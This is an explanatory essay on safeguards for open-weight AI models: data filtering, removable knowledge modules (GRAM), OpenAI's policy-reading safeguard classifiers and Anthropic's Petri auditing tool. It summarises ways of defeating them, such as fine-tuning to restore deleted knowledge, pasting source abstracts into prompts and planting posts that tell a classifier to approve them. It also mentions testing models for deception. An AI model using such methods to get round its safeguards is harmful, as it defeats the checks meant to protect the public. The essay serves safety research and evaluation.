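Data filters can remove many harmless documents along with the hazardous ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. One response is to filter smaller pieces of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens reduced unwanted abilities as much as removing whole documents, with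 less damage to useful abilities. A developer could then keep most of a virology textbook and remove only the dangerous passages.

Shilov and colleagues, in a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, confined what a model learned about an unwanted subject to weights they could delete. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved some of them for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only those weights. During training on other articles, the researchers switched the biology weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the biology weights to zero.

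Missing labels do less harm with this method than with filtering. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it. With confined weights, the biology section has already specialised, so training on an unlabelled biology article mostly changes that section. However, training is slower, because the model needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge.

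### How modular training works

In July 2026 AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, published a more flexible version developed with Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls it GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. GRAM is meant to produce many versions of a model, each with different knowledge, from one training run.

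The researchers add a small block of weights, called a module, to every layer for each sensitive subject. The output of the enlarged part of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input, $E_{\text{core}}$ is the general-purpose block, and $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$. The switch $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

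When the model trains on a virology paper, the core (the general-purpose weights) and the virology module are both on and predict the next token together. Training always changes the module but changes the core only some of the time, which was half the time in the main experiment. Freezing the core more often would keep more of the virology knowledge in the module, but would make the model worse at virology when the module is on. When the model trains on ordinary text, training changes the core, and the researchers sometimes switch on a random module so that the core works well with or without it.

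After training, the developer can delete the virology module. Four modules allow 16 combinations, so a biosecurity laboratory could get the virology module without the cybersecurity one. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers of open models could delete the sensitive modules before release. A developer could still offer the complete version to vetted customers through an API, but would have to protect the deleted weights from theft.

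### What the modular experiments found

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on children's stories, with separate modules for four topics. They scored each model by the fraction of training an ordinary model needed to predict the text equally well. With a topic's module on, the GRAM model scored 0.99 on that topic, almost the same as a fully trained ordinary model. With the deadlines module off, it scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without those stories. A model without knowledge of a topic can still predict much of the text because it has learned English and been trained on other stories.

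A larger model, with 800 million weights, had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to normal. GRAM needed one training run to produce the five versions the researchers compared, while filtering needed five. When they labelled only half the training data, models scored 0.60 on the removed subjects with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, so GRAM removed much more.

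The researchers also tested a simpler method, in which they trained a model on filtered data and then trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each sensitive subject. This did nearly as well as GRAM in the main tests. GRAM's main advantages were that it handled missing labels better and that users could combine several modules without making the model worse.

The researchers repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, up to 5 billion weights. Measured against an ordinary model of the same size, the removal became more effective as the models grew. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

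The resistance to fine-tuning is hard to compare across studies, because the attacks differed so much in size.

| Study | Largest model | Tokens used to restore the knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, filtering | Undisclosed | Not tested | Unknown |
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 6.9 billion weights | 305 million | Substantial resistance throughout |
| Shilov and colleagues, removable weights | 254 million weights | 92 million | Restored to an ordinary model's level |
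| Roland and colleagues, removable modules | 5 billion weights | About 0.5 million | Resisted about as well as filtering |

The attack on GRAM used about one six-hundredth as much text as the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it represents a limited attacker and expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues' attack recovered all of the knowledge, but it needed about as much text as attacks on models trained on filtered data, which took 85 to 92 million tokens. An older method of removing knowledge after training failed after only 13 million.

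Less than three weeks after the modular research was published, Amodei cited it as a promising way to make open models safer, but it is far from ready for that. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 560 times as many weights as the largest model in the study. The researchers measured how well models predicted text, not whether they could carry out dangerous tasks, and they don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that GRAM has not been used in any Claude model and that the company is "not sure it ever will be."

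### When users supply the missing knowledge

Neither filtering nor modular training stops a user from giving the model the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues asked filtered models 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could find such a passage itself.

Another safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous material disrupts its internal processing. This made it harder for the models to use the abstracts. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied abstracts, no model resisted, not even those with both protections.

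O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can give the model a search tool could also search without it, so the model may add little. That is convincing when the person needs a fact stated plainly in one paper, but less so when they need to combine 50 papers or work out why an experiment failed, because a general model may be good at that without having been trained on the subject.

Hacking is a harder case because much of it depends on ordinary programming skill. When Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, the model kept most of its hacking skill. GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, and nobody tested whether deleting it stopped a model from writing exploits, so it doesn't show that modular training would do better. Roland and colleagues accept that some dangerous abilities may overlap too much with useful ones for any method to separate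 them.

### OpenAI's policy classifier

OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models are for people who want their own model to be safe. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that they read a written policy and a piece of text, then decide whether the text breaks the policy and give their reasoning. For example, a gaming forum could write a rule against posts that explain how to cheat. If it later decided to allow such posts about old single-player games, it would only have to edit the rule. To make the same change with a traditional classifier, the forum would usually have to collect new examples and retrain the classifier.

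In the hardest test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a model had to apply several policies to the same text and got credit only if every decision was right.

| Model | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
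| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |

OpenAI had therefore given away models that were better at this task than its flagship model, though not as good as the tool it used itself. The released models did slightly worse than GPT-5 on a public test of toxic chat messages. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them.

The smaller model fits on a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed, but reasoning about every message is slow and expensive. In some recent launches, OpenAI spent up to 16% of its total computing on this kind of check. OpenAI saves money by using small, fast classifiers to choose which messages the reasoning model checks.

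OpenAI's safeguard models might also be fooled by a post that tells them to approve it. OpenAI tested a similar attack in chat, where a user tried to override the operator's instructions. The larger safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both worse than the ordinary gpt-oss models, though OpenAI doesn't recommend the safeguard models for chat.

Discord, the moderation company SafetyKit and the consultancy Tomoro tested the models early. ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety tools for online platforms, also tested them and helped OpenAI prepare the release. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox founded ROOST with $27 million. The list of early testers shows that platforms were interested, but not how many use the models regularly or how much harm the models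 prevent.

### Anthropic's auditing tools

In October 2025, Anthropic published Petri, software for finding problems in models. It automates conversations that would take a researcher hours to set up. The researcher describes a situation, such as an assistant discovering fraud at the company it works for. One AI model plays the people and tools in the scene, and another reads the transcript and scores the tested model for behaviour such as deception. Petri works on open and closed models, but users have to pay for the tokens that all three models process.

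Anthropic's circuit-tracing software, released earlier that year, shows which internal features contributed to a model's answer. It needs the model's weights, so outsiders can use it on open models but not on Claude. It also needs a second model trained to translate the first one's internal activity into features people can interpret, which makes it harder to use on a new or very large model. Both tools can help a developer find a fault before release, but the developer still has to fix it.

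### What open-weight developers have adopted

By August 2025, several frontier developers, including OpenAI and Meta, had said that they filtered harmful material from their training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues complained that none of these developers explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep these details secret for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright claims. This secrecy makes filtering harder for others to copy. The *Deep Ignorance* team published its code, data and models, so it may have helped open developers more than Anthropic's short report did.

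Among the leading Chinese developers, Moonshot has come closest to these methods by removing cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training data. It published the effect on one internal test, which is more than many American developers have disclosed about their filters. But there is no sign that it got the idea from Anthropic or OpenAI. The filters that Z.ai and DeepSeek use protect only their own services. No leading open-weight developer appears to have reported using modular training.

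Some developers publish even less. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's model was the most capable from China when it came out in November 2025. Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K2.5, in early 2026 without a safety report, which left outsiders to evaluate it after anyone could download it. Cursor then built Composer 2 on K2.5, so programmers were soon using a product based on a model whose developer had published no safety tests.

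The *Deep Ignorance* filter added less than 1% to the computation required, so computation doesn't explain why so few developers have shown that they filter dangerous biology out of their training data. A developer must decide to filter before training begins, and it can't be sure that the filter works until it has trained a model. But few customers would miss detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous. Programmers do want a model that can find security flaws in their code, and removing this skill would make the product worse at one of the main things people use it for.
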